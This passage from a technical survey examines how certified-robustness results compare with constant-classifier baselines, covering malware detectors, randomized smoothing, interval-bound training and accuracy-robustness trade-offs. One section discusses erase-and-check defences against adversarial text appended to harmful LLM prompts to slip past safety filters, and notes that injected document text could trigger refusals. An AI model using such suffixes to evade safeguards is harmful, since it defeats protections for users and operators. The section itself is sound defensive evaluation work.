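| Fashion-MNIST shirts | 83.1% | 79.4–87.5% | 0.0018 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 cats-dogs | 68.0% | 61.6–76.1% | 0.0018 | 5.8 |

For ℓ1 changes, the feature-convex radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. On Malimg, they were about a hundred times larger than those from randomized smoothing. For ℓ2 changes, they were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing.

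The 50% line makes little difference to the first two tasks but a lot to the last, cats and dogs. With cats as the sensitive class, the certified curve starts at 68%, only 18 points above that line, and the classifier labels 32% of dogs as cats. Pfrommer and colleagues left one method out of this task because its accuracy stayed near 50% throughout training. The choice of sensitive class also matters. Without the transformation φ or any altered copies of the training images, balanced test accuracy was 57.3% with cats as the sensitive class and 63.9% with dogs.

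The Malimg result does not give a false-positive rate for real software. Licences generally prevent the distribution of clean programs, so Pfrommer and colleagues instead separated one malware family, with 2,949 files, from an equal number drawn from the 24 other families, and certified the second group. An accuracy of 97.9% means the classifier wrongly flags about 2% of that one family, and benign programs are far more varied. Pfrommer and colleagues also warn that an ℓ1 radius of r bytes has little immediate practical value, because a small change such as reordering unrelated instructions can alter many bytes.

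### Certified malware detectors on balanced test sets

Three studies from 2023 to 2026 do use benign programs, in roughly the same number as malicious ones. A constant classifier therefore scores near 50% on their data, far below the 98% in the opening example.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, smooth a detector by deleting each byte of a file with probability p_del and taking a vote over many shortened copies. The certified radius is the number of bytes that an attacker may insert, delete or replace. With an ordinary majority vote it is

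r = ln(1.5 − p) / ln(p_del), rounded down,

where p is the winning label's share of the vote. For a constant classifier p = 1, which gives the largest radius that the method can certify. The next table puts that limit beside the reported results on two collections of Windows programs.

| Dataset | p_del | Clean accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Constant classifier's radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
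| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

The median radius is almost the same as a constant classifier's in every row. It depends on p_del and on whether the vote is nearly unanimous for at least half the files, but hardly at all on whether the detector classifies files correctly. At p_del = 99%, accuracy is 11 points lower on VTFeed than on Sleipnir2, yet the median radius is 68 bytes on both.

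Huang and colleagues report 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes on Sleipnir2. A classifier that always answers "benign" gets 50.3%, so including this baseline would not change the conclusion.

They also let the user lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which has the same effect as raising τ. This increased the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582, with no loss of accuracy. By their formula, a radius of 582 bytes at p_del = 99.5% is possible only if about 5% of the votes are enough to flag a file. The largest possible radius for a benign file is then 11 bytes. If the required share fell to zero, the detector would flag every file and the radius for malicious files would have no limit, so the 582-byte radius is meaningful only because accuracy held up at the same threshold.

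In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) cut each file into chunks, classify each chunk separately and take a vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous patch can change only the votes of the chunks it touches. The dataset has 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious files, so a constant classifier that always answers "benign" would be about 51% accurate if the test set has the same mix.

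Here the constant-classifier baseline changes how to interpret the results for large patches. With a patch of 30% of the file, the twelve detectors have certified accuracies between 68.9% and 80.9%, all above the baseline. At 40%, the range is 42.1% to 65.8%, and three detectors are below the baseline. At 45%, all twelve are below it, and the best reaches 42.4%. At 50%, none of them certifies any files.

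Part of this drop comes from the voting procedure, which, like Deep Partition Aggregation, cannot certify even a constant classifier once the attacker controls half the votes. Short files lose their certificates at much smaller patch sizes. A 10,000-byte file splits into three chunks of up to 4,096 bytes, and even a small patch might touch two of them, which is enough to reverse a unanimous vote.

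Gibert and colleagues then attack 500 malicious files and report the share that each detector still catches. With up to 10,000 bytes of added content, an undefended detector drops from 94.2% to 85.0%, while the chunk-based version drops from 96.8% to 95.8%, with 95.4% certified. A classifier that always answers "malicious" would score 100% in every column of this test. The chunk-based detector is not such a classifier, because its accuracy on the clean test set, which contains both classes, is 96.1%. That accuracy and its 96.8% on the malicious files imply a false-positive rate of about 4.6%, again assuming the same mix of classes. At that rate, it would block about 46 good files and catch 19 bad ones in the opening example.

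Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, also run their main attack on malware alone. They rewrite malicious programs with a tool that changes the code but keeps its function, and add noise to the features the detector uses. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, their smoothed detector catches 99.6% of the files, against 84.1% for the undefended one. The tables also list precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, but it is necessarily 100% in every row because the test contains no benign files.

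Another experiment in the same study shows the danger of such a test. Giri and colleagues trained two versions of MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and corrupted random bytes in benign and malicious files. The false-positive rates in this table follow from their accuracy, precision and detection figures.

| Bytes corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended: malware caught | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.96% | 100% |
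| Undefended: benign files flagged | 1.9% | 5.2% | 16% | 38% | 68% |
| Smoothed: malware caught | 97.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Smoothed: benign files flagged | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

As the corruption increases, the undefended network gets closer to labeling every file malicious. A test on malware alone would show it improving and would rank it above the smoothed version at every corruption level. The main detector does not have this problem. Its false-positive rate is only about 1% on mixed files with 40% noise.

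The certificates of Giri and colleagues are less convincing. They use the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues, which assumes Gaussian noise on every coordinate, but Giri and colleagues set a fifth of the feature groups to zero and add noise to only a tenth of the remaining features. Most features therefore reach the base classifier unchanged in most copies, and a tiny change to one of them could reverse the vote. The paper also plots radii only for malicious files, and a constant classifier would have the largest radius the procedure allows on every one of them.

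### Certified filters for harmful prompts

The same asymmetry arises in filters that screen requests to a language model. A user who wants harmful content may add text to the request to get it past the filter. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose a defence called erase-and-check, which in its simplest form protects against text added at the end of a prompt. It erases the last token (a word or piece of a word), then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter finds any of them harmful.

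If the attacker adds at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the defence catches every attacked prompt whose original the filter detects. For every attack length up to d, certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues report 92% with Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model they trained for the task.

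A filter that flags every prompt also has a certified score of 100%, for attacks of any length. The score is therefore no evidence that the DistilBERT filter is better than this one, and the defence has to be judged by how many safe prompts it lets through. Kumar and colleagues measured this for three kinds of attack.

| Attack covered | Filter | Tokens covered (d) | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
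| Text added at the end | Llama 2 | 20 | 3% |
| Text added at the end | DistilBERT | 20 | 2% |
| One block inserted anywhere | DistilBERT | 30 | 1.7% |
| Separate tokens inserted anywhere | DistilBERT | 6 | 0.8% |

These rates are low, and both filters are far from constant. But a larger d brings the defence closer to a constant classifier, because every extra version is another chance to flag a safe prompt. If a filter made independent errors on 1% of safe texts, checking 21 versions would flag 19% of safe prompts. Real errors on nearly identical texts tend to coincide, which keeps the rate down. Inserted blocks require many more versions, and Llama 2 could cover only 12 inserted tokens before its accuracy on safe prompts fell significantly. The certified accuracy stayed at 92% throughout, so it did not reflect this decline.

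The DistilBERT figures come from 120 safe prompts, so 1.7% is two prompts and 0.8% is one. With two errors in 120, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, and real users may ask more borderline questions. Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that flags 2% of safe prompts refuses about 20 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops.

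Kumar and colleagues do not certify safe prompts, because users have no reason to make their own requests look harmful. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt. But if part of it comes from a web page or a shared document, whoever wrote that part could use it to get the request refused. The same applies to a malware detector if someone wants a competitor's program blocked. Then the benign class needs certificates too, and "always malicious" is no longer a strong baseline, because it misclassifies every benign input.

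### The figures that a certificate needs beside it

Each of the usual scores can make some constant classifier look good or conceal something that matters in use.

| Score | Best result for a constant classifier | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy over all inputs | Share of the most common class | Failure on the rarer class |
| Certified accuracy on the sensitive class | 100% | False alarms |
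| Class-averaged certified accuracy | 50% with two classes | How common each class is and what its errors cost |
| Certified accuracy at equal clean accuracies | 50%, by coin toss | Results at the threshold actually in use |
| Median certified radius | The largest radius the method allows | Whether the predictions are right |

A paper on a task with one sensitive class should report the certified accuracy on that class at each radius and, at the same threshold, the false-positive rate on unaltered inputs of the other class. It should also say how many test inputs each class has, so that readers can recalculate the results for the mix they expect, and where the benign inputs came from. If an attacker could profit from false alarms, the paper should also report the certified accuracy on the second class.

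The threshold should be chosen on data outside the test set, at a false-positive rate that an operator could accept. For a rare threat, that rate may be 0.1% or less, and confirming it takes a large benign sample. Observing no false alarms on 120 benign inputs rules out only rates above about 2.5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms.

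## How trained defences drift towards a single output

Robust training and the noise added in smoothing can unintentionally move a model towards a constant classifier, as an operator does deliberately by raising a detector's threshold.

### A class that disappears under noise

Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly from −2 to 2. The base classifier answers A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere, and it is always right. At the centre, a noisy copy gets the label A if the noise is between −1 and 1, so A's share of the vote is

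2Φ(1/σ) − 1.

A's share is highest at the centre, and even there it falls below one half once σ exceeds about 1.48. Beyond that noise level, the smoothed classifier outputs B everywhere.

| σ | A's share of votes at the centre | Where the smoothed classifier says A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | −1.00 to 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
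| 1 | 68.3% | −0.93 to 0.93 | 93% | 100% | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 57.6% | −0.74 to 0.74 | 74% | 100% | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 52.5% | −0.48 to 0.48 | 48% | 100% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | nowhere | 0% | 100% | 0.02, for B |

In the last row, the smoothed classifier is constant even though its base classifier is perfect. Its certified radius at the centre is only 0.02, because the certificate depends on the vote and B receives just 50.5% of it. A small certified radius therefore does not prove that a classifier still distinguishes between classes.

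### Shrinking regions in many dimensions

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this shrinkage is general. If the base classifier assigns a class only within a bounded region, enough noise shrinks the region, and still more removes it. A flat boundary stays where it is, because equally many noisy copies of a point on it land on each side. Near the edge of a bounded region there is more space outside than inside, so more copies land outside and the class loses votes.

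The effect is stronger in high dimensions because noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a total length of about σ√d. With two classes, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 1.48 in one dimension, 0.65 in three and 0.14 in fifty. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it would vanish at about 0.018. In Mohapatra and colleagues' general bound, a ball of radius R vanishes once σ exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of classes. The bound is conservative because it treats the class as surviving wherever it has at least 1/c of the votes. A certificate requires more than half, so with many classes a region can lose all its certificates while it still wins some votes.

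They also studied cone-shaped regions, which extend without limit in some directions. Noise pushes the tip of the cone back by a distance proportional to σ, but the region never vanishes. On CIFAR-10, their theorem covers any cone whose sides are within 83.2 degrees of its axis, including ones that are almost flat.

The bound for balls may not apply to networks trained on noisy images, because they can learn class regions that extend far beyond the ball containing the images. Every image with pixel values from 0 to 1 lies in a ball of radius √d/2, and Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class confined to this ball has no certificates at σ = 0.708 or above, in any number of dimensions. But noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the base classifier labels those inputs too. Mohapatra and colleagues' own networks still recognize some images of every class at σ = 1.

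### Class accuracies under smoothing

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10 with networks trained and smoothed at the same noise level. The overall accuracies in the table are their ACR divided by their mean radius for correct predictions.

| σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, worst class | 67.8% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
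| Accuracy, best class | 93.4% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 61.2% | 53.2% | 41.0% |
| Accuracy, all classes | 82% | 75% | 64% | 47% | 35% | 27% | 18% |
| ACR | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mean radius, correct predictions only | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

The last row rises throughout, even as accuracy on the worst class falls almost to zero. The gap between the best and worst classes widens from 26 points to 52 at σ = 1, then narrows to 40 because accuracy on the best class also falls. A constant classifier would score 100% on one class and zero on the others, so these networks are approaching its overall accuracy of 10% without becoming constant.

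Networks trained without noise come much closer to a single output when smoothed. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the network that Mohapatra and colleagues tested had class accuracies from 78% to 96%. When they smoothed it at σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on the best one. On ImageNet at the same noise level, accuracy was zero on at least three quarters of the classes and 56% on the best one.

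Training with noise prevents most of this collapse, but it can also make a classifier assign most of one class to another. In an example based on one of their constructions, all of class 1 is at 0, while 90% of class 2 is at −0.1 and the other 10% is at 0.9. Noise with σ = 0.5 makes the points 0 and −0.1 nearly indistinguishable. A larger share of class 1 is at these points, so the best classifier for the noisy data predicts class 1 at both. After smoothing with the same noise, accuracy is 100% on class 1 and 10% on class 2, although the original classes do not overlap.

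Training on more noisy copies of each image raised accuracy on the worst class only up to a point. At σ = 1, it rose from 22% with one copy to 28% with ten, but fell to 3% with fifty. At σ = 0.5 with fifty copies, accuracy was zero on the worst class and 87% on the best. This neglect of some classes was unintended, whereas easy-image training deliberately discards hard images to raise the ACR.

### Adversarial training and the harder class

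Adversarial training also widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 in total. The table gives accuracies for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

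| Training and test | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 88.7% | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 23.5 points on cats and only 4.3 on cars. Cats also gained the least accuracy under attack, where the ordinary network scored zero on every class. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so class frequency cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues observed similar differences with another dataset, another network design, ℓ2 attacks and randomized smoothing.

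A lower average accuracy might widen the gaps by itself, so Xu and colleagues also analysed a simple case with two equally common classes. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, and the harder class is more spread out. They proved that the best linear classifier under attack has its boundary closer to the harder class than the best ordinary one does. In their illustration, the centres are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the variances are 2 and 1. The best ordinary boundary mislabels 1.1% of the harder class and 0.8% of the easier one. Optimizing the boundary against changes of up to 0.5 per coordinate shifts these error rates to 1.5% and 0.5%, and optimizing it against changes of up to 1.5 shifts them to 3.2% and 0.1%.

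Fair Robust Learning, the proposed remedy, limits how far any class's error may exceed the average, both on unaltered inputs and under attack. It splits the error under attack into inputs the classifier already mislabels and inputs it labels correctly until an attack changes the label. An attack can't change a constant classifier's output, so penalizing only the second part would favour such a classifier. The limit on each class's error on unaltered inputs rules it out.

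*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) balances errors across both the true classes of attacked images and the wrong classes assigned to them, and reports a significant improvement. A constant classifier is the extreme case of imbalance in the wrong classes, because all its errors go to one label. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory after several attempts to improve it.

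### Why training with interval bounds can stall at ln K

Certified training usually relies on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the range of values each pixel can take under attack, then calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) takes the lower limit of the true class's score and the upper limit of every other class's score at the last layer, and trains the network on the loss from these worst-case scores. If the true class still has the highest score, the prediction is certified.

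The limits can be far too wide in an untrained network. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs with random weights of +1 or −1. The sum is typically about ten times as large as one input because the values largely cancel, but the width of its range is a hundred times that of one input because widths always add. Over several layers, the ranges become much wider than the differences between the scores.

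The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which *Certified Training* (2022) writes for one input as

ln(1 + Σ exp(y_j − y_t)),

where y_t is the score of the true class and the sum runs over the other classes. If all K scores are equal, every term in the sum is 1 and the loss is ln K, or 2.303 for ten classes.

Suppose the true class leads every other class by a margin m, and the bounds allow each lead to be wrong by up to w. With K classes, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(w − m)). For K = 10, m = 2 and w = 5, it is 5.20. Halving all the weights and biases in the last layer halves both m and w, which lowers the loss to 3.72. Scaling them to a tenth of their original size lowers it to 2.58, and setting them to zero lowers it to 2.303.

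Shrinking the last layer therefore reduces the loss even though it destroys the network's ability to tell classes apart. Because the loss is a convex function of the scale, zero is the best scale whenever w is at least as large as m on average over the training set. Once the last layer's weights are zero, the earlier layers receive no training signal, so the loss can stall at ln K. Any small difference left in the biases then gives every input the same label. A network with narrower bounds could reach a lower loss if training found one.

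### Schedules and starting weights

The standard precaution is to start with an easier problem by raising the attack radius ε slowly from zero to its target, as Gowal and colleagues do. At ε = 0 the bounds have no width, so the network first learns to separate the classes and then has to keep its bounds narrow as ε grows. They report that this schedule is necessary. Their total loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the worst-case loss, and they reduce κ from 1 to 1/2 during training.

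Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training purely on interval bounds "frequently leads to divergence". Their method, CROWN-IBP, mixes in a tighter bound. Later refinements include special starting weights, extra normalization layers and a penalty on wide bounds, which together shorten training.

Tighter bounds alone do not solve the problem. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared five kinds of bound on four datasets, and none of the tight ones consistently beat the loose interval bounds. The paper attributes this partly to jumps in the loss and to the loss's sensitivity to changes in the weights, which make training harder. When Zhang and colleagues trained with a tighter bound and increased ε, the weights in one layer stopped growing and later shrank slightly, while the share of images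 without a certificate rose. They suspect that this kind of training restricts the network too much at large radii.

When the schedule works, the bounds become tight. For Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.6% of test images, and a far slower exact method certified 32.0%. But tight bounds don't prove that training succeeded, because a constant network's bounds have zero width. On a small-image version of ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of images at ε = 1/255, compared with 0.1% for the constant classifier they used as a reference.

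### Certified training since 2024

Current methods score well above the constant classifier baseline, but progress at larger radii is slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods with an automated search. For each test, the table gives the highest certified accuracy they list for a retuned network, and that network's clean accuracy.

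| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Constant line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.0% | 11.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | 0.5% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 32.0% in 2018 to 35.4% now, which widens the lead over a constant classifier from 22 points to 25. Among the retuned networks, IBP, the oldest of the four methods, gives the best result at this radius. MTL-IBP combines the worst-case loss with the loss from an ordinary attack.

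Kaulen and colleagues found that moving gradually from ordinary to worst-case loss, a step some later work had dropped, was still crucial for the best results with IBP and CROWN-IBP. MTL-IBP also improved on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with more initial training on unaltered images. Their figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose settings on the test set, as is common in the field. When they used separate validation images, the results were almost always worse. Their search also excluded settings below a minimum accuracy, such as 25% certified and 40% clean at 8/255, so the results do not show how often training collapses.

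Interval-trained networks can also withstand real attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that pure IBP outperformed a strong form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

### Checks that reveal the drift

An overall score can hide complete failure on some classes. Certified accuracy of 35.4% on CIFAR-10 could mean 35.4% on each class, or 59% on six classes and zero on the other four. Measures of smoothness don't reveal this failure either. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that adversarial and certified training both greatly reduce "loss fragmentation", the breaking up of the loss around an input into many separate pieces, though a constant network would do even better on that measure.

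The easiest check for this drift is a histogram of predicted labels. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, each label should appear about 1,000 times, whereas a constant classifier would give all 10,000 images the same label. For randomized smoothing, the histogram must use the smoothed classifier's predictions and count abstentions separately. In the one-dimensional example at σ = 1.5, the base classifier predicts A on half the inputs, but the smoothed classifier never does. A balanced histogram does not show that the predictions are correct, since random guessing would also produce one.

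Certified accuracy for each class, at every reported radius, shows which classes the defence fails to certify. In a drifting defence, accuracy on some classes falls to zero at much smaller radii than on others. With 1,000 test images per class, a result near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. A sample of 500 images in total has only 50 per class, which raises the standard error to seven points.

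A score of zero can also come from the verification method. Zhang and colleagues checked one interval-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.4 with three methods. Interval bounds certified 83.2% of the images, while two usually tighter methods certified 0.4% and 0.02%. The network had not collapsed, and its clean accuracy for each class would have confirmed that.

The number of classes the classifier never predicts is a useful summary when there are too many classes for a histogram. It differs from the number of classes with zero accuracy, because a classifier may predict a class only for the wrong inputs. The test set must be large, because even a perfect classifier would leave about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels unused on 500 randomly chosen images.

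During certified training, the ordinary and worst-case losses should each be compared with ln K, where K is the number of classes. This is 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for ten, 5.298 for 200 and 6.908 for 1,000. If both losses settle at ln K, the network probably gives every class the same score and has learned nothing. If only the worst-case loss is at or above ln K, the network may still separate the classes while its bounds are too wide, which is a reason to increase ε more slowly. With uneven classes the reference value is lower, for example 0.098 for a 98% to 2% split, because a network can match the class frequencies without using the input.

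This check does not detect a constant classifier with confident scores. If a network always scores "cat" five points above the other nine classes, its average loss on CIFAR-10 is about 4.6, or twice ln 10. That loss could be mistaken for an ordinary failure to converge, but the histogram of predicted labels would show a single bar.

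## When no classifier can beat a constant, and what that says about accuracy and robustness

Poor training can leave a defence no better than a constant classifier, but on some data, at some radii, no classifier has higher robust accuracy than a constant one. (Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk, here in the corrupted-instance sense that evaluators use.) Better training cannot help in such a case, so it is worth checking for one first.

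### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust risk into two parts:

robust risk = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within the attack radius ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its robust risk is natural error.

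Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which no classifier can beat a constant one. The inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. They compare the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error and here reproduces the true labels, with a classifier that always outputs "positive".

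| | Bayes-optimal classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust risk | 1 | 1/2 |

The Bayes-optimal classifier fails on every input under attack because the attacker can always move the input into a stripe with the other label. Any classifier fails on at least half of all inputs under attack. Each input in a negative stripe has a positive counterpart exactly ε to its right, and the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. Whatever label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two.

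The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict completely, even for someone who knows every true label and has unlimited data and computing power. It doesn't show how often real data look like this, and the conflict depends heavily on the width of the stripes. If the stripes have width w and the attack radius is r, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a robust accuracy of 1 − 2r/w, ignoring the two ends, until this reaches zero at r = w/2.

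| Attack radius | Bayes-optimal classifier | Constant classifier | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w/10 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| w/4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| w/2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| w (the published example) | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Up to a radius of w/4, the classifier with the lowest natural error also has the lowest robust risk, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The proof pairs inputs that are 2r apart on opposite sides of each boundary. The published example uses a radius four times that limit.

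The example also depends on how one counts errors. An attack of size ε moves an input into a stripe where the other label is true, but the corrupted-instance definition still counts the old label as correct. The error-region definition uses the true label of the altered input, which reverses the ranking, so the Bayes-optimal classifier has a risk of 0 and the constant classifier a risk of 1.

Zhang and colleagues used their split to build a training method, TRADES. It minimizes a loss for accuracy plus a weighted penalty on outputs that change inside the perturbation ball. On the striped data, the solution approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as the penalty's weight goes to zero, and the constant classifier as the weight grows without limit.

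### Two Gaussian classes of unequal size

The stripes are artificial, but a constant classifier can also be optimal for two ordinary overlapping clouds of data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, each with variance 1 in every direction. The attacker may move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

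They first show that for any classifier, there is one with a single flat boundary that does at least as well on both clean and attacked inputs. For each class, the inputs that fail under attack are those within ε of the region where the classifier gives the wrong label. Of all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space, which has a flat boundary, gains the least when it grows by ε in every direction. The problem therefore reduces to one dimension and one threshold.

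In one dimension, an input from the upper class survives the attack if it is more than ε above the threshold. That has the same probability as landing above the threshold in a cloud centred at μ − ε. The same holds for the lower class with a centre at −μ + ε. Robust classification is thus ordinary classification with the two clouds moved closer together, and in any number of dimensions the mean μ shrinks to

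μ × (1 − ε/‖μ‖), or zero if that is negative.

Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can shift both class distributions to the same centre. The altered inputs then carry no information about their class, so no classifier can do better than always predicting the larger class.

For a worked case, take μ = 2 in one dimension, with 90% of inputs in the upper class. Write m = 2 − ε for the shrunken mean. The best threshold is at −t, where t = ln(9)/(2m), and the best robust accuracy is

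0.9 Φ(m + t) + 0.1 Φ(m − t).

The table compares the best classifier for each ε with the one that is best on clean data, whose threshold stays at −0.55. A constant classifier scores 90% at every ε.

| ε | Best threshold | Robust accuracy, best for this ε | Smaller class, under attack | Clean accuracy, best for this ε | Robust accuracy, best on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 98.8% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
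| 0.5 | −0.73 | 96.6% | 77.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| 1 | −1.10 | 93.0% | 46.1% | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 90.1% | 4.5% | 94.2% | 81.6% |
| 2 | none | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 66.7% |

At ε = 1.5, the best possible classifier is only 0.1 points more accurate under attack than a constant one, and it correctly classifies fewer than one in twenty attacked examples from the smaller class. As ε grows, it gets closer to always giving the same output, as badly trained networks do, but here that is optimal. The classifier that is best on clean data does not change with ε, and its accuracy under attack falls below the constant classifier's from about ε = 1.08.

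Below ε = 2, the best robust classifier is never exactly constant. At ε = 1.5 it still has a clean accuracy of 94.2%, so it remains useful on unattacked inputs. Robust accuracy alone does not measure this usefulness.

### Why unequal classes create a conflict

If the two classes are equally common, the best threshold is zero for every ε, because the clouds and the attack are both symmetric about zero. The classifier that is best on clean data is therefore also best under attack, although its robust accuracy falls from 97.7% at ε = 0 to 84.1% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2.

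With unequal classes, the threshold that is best on clean data is where the two classes, weighted by size, are equally dense. An attack of size ε puts at risk the larger class's inputs up to ε above the threshold and the smaller class's inputs up to ε below it. The densities at the outer edges of these two zones are unequal. In the worked case with ε = 1, the larger class is three times as dense at its edge as the smaller class at its own, so lowering the threshold slightly saves three inputs for each one it loses. The threshold that is best under attack moves further into the smaller class as ε grows, and no classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues stress that this holds for any predictor, including deep networks, however much data it learns from.

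"Trade-off" can mean either that the best achievable robust accuracy is lower than the best achievable clean accuracy, or that no single classifier can achieve both. Balanced Gaussian classes have only the first kind of trade-off, as do the stripes at radii up to w/4.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows that even balanced classes can have the second kind of conflict if the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the clouds. Suppose the attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1, an ℓ∞ attack. One feature has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a hundred others have means of ±0.1. Together the weak features are as informative as the strong one, but the attacker can shift all their means to zero. The best classifier for clean data uses every feature and gets 92.1% without an attack and 73.8% with one. The best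 robust classifier ignores the weak features and gets 84.1% without an attack and 81.6% with one. Both classifiers stay far above the 50% that a constant classifier gets, so the conflict does not depend on a constant classifier being competitive.

With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with class shares of 35%, 30% and 35% and centres in a row at −μ, 0 and μ. If μ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the best classifier that keeps the middle class has a robust accuracy of about 60%, while one that splits the line at zero and never predicts the middle class reaches 65%. The change is abrupt as ε grows. At ε = 0.35 the best thresholds still give the middle class a clean accuracy of about 62%, but at a very slightly larger ε the best classifier never predicts that class. A class missing from the predicted labels is therefore not always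 a sign of failed training.

### A cap for any dataset

Real data do not come with known distributions, but for two classes there is a way to compute the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could have on a given sample. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, describe it as follows. Link two inputs if they belong to different classes and the attacker can turn both into the same altered input. Under a norm, this means that they are at most 2ε apart. A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one input of each linked pair. Then find a matching, which is a set of links that share no inputs, and make it as large as possible. Each link in the matching costs at least one error, so

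highest robust accuracy = 1 − (links in the largest matching) / (number of inputs).

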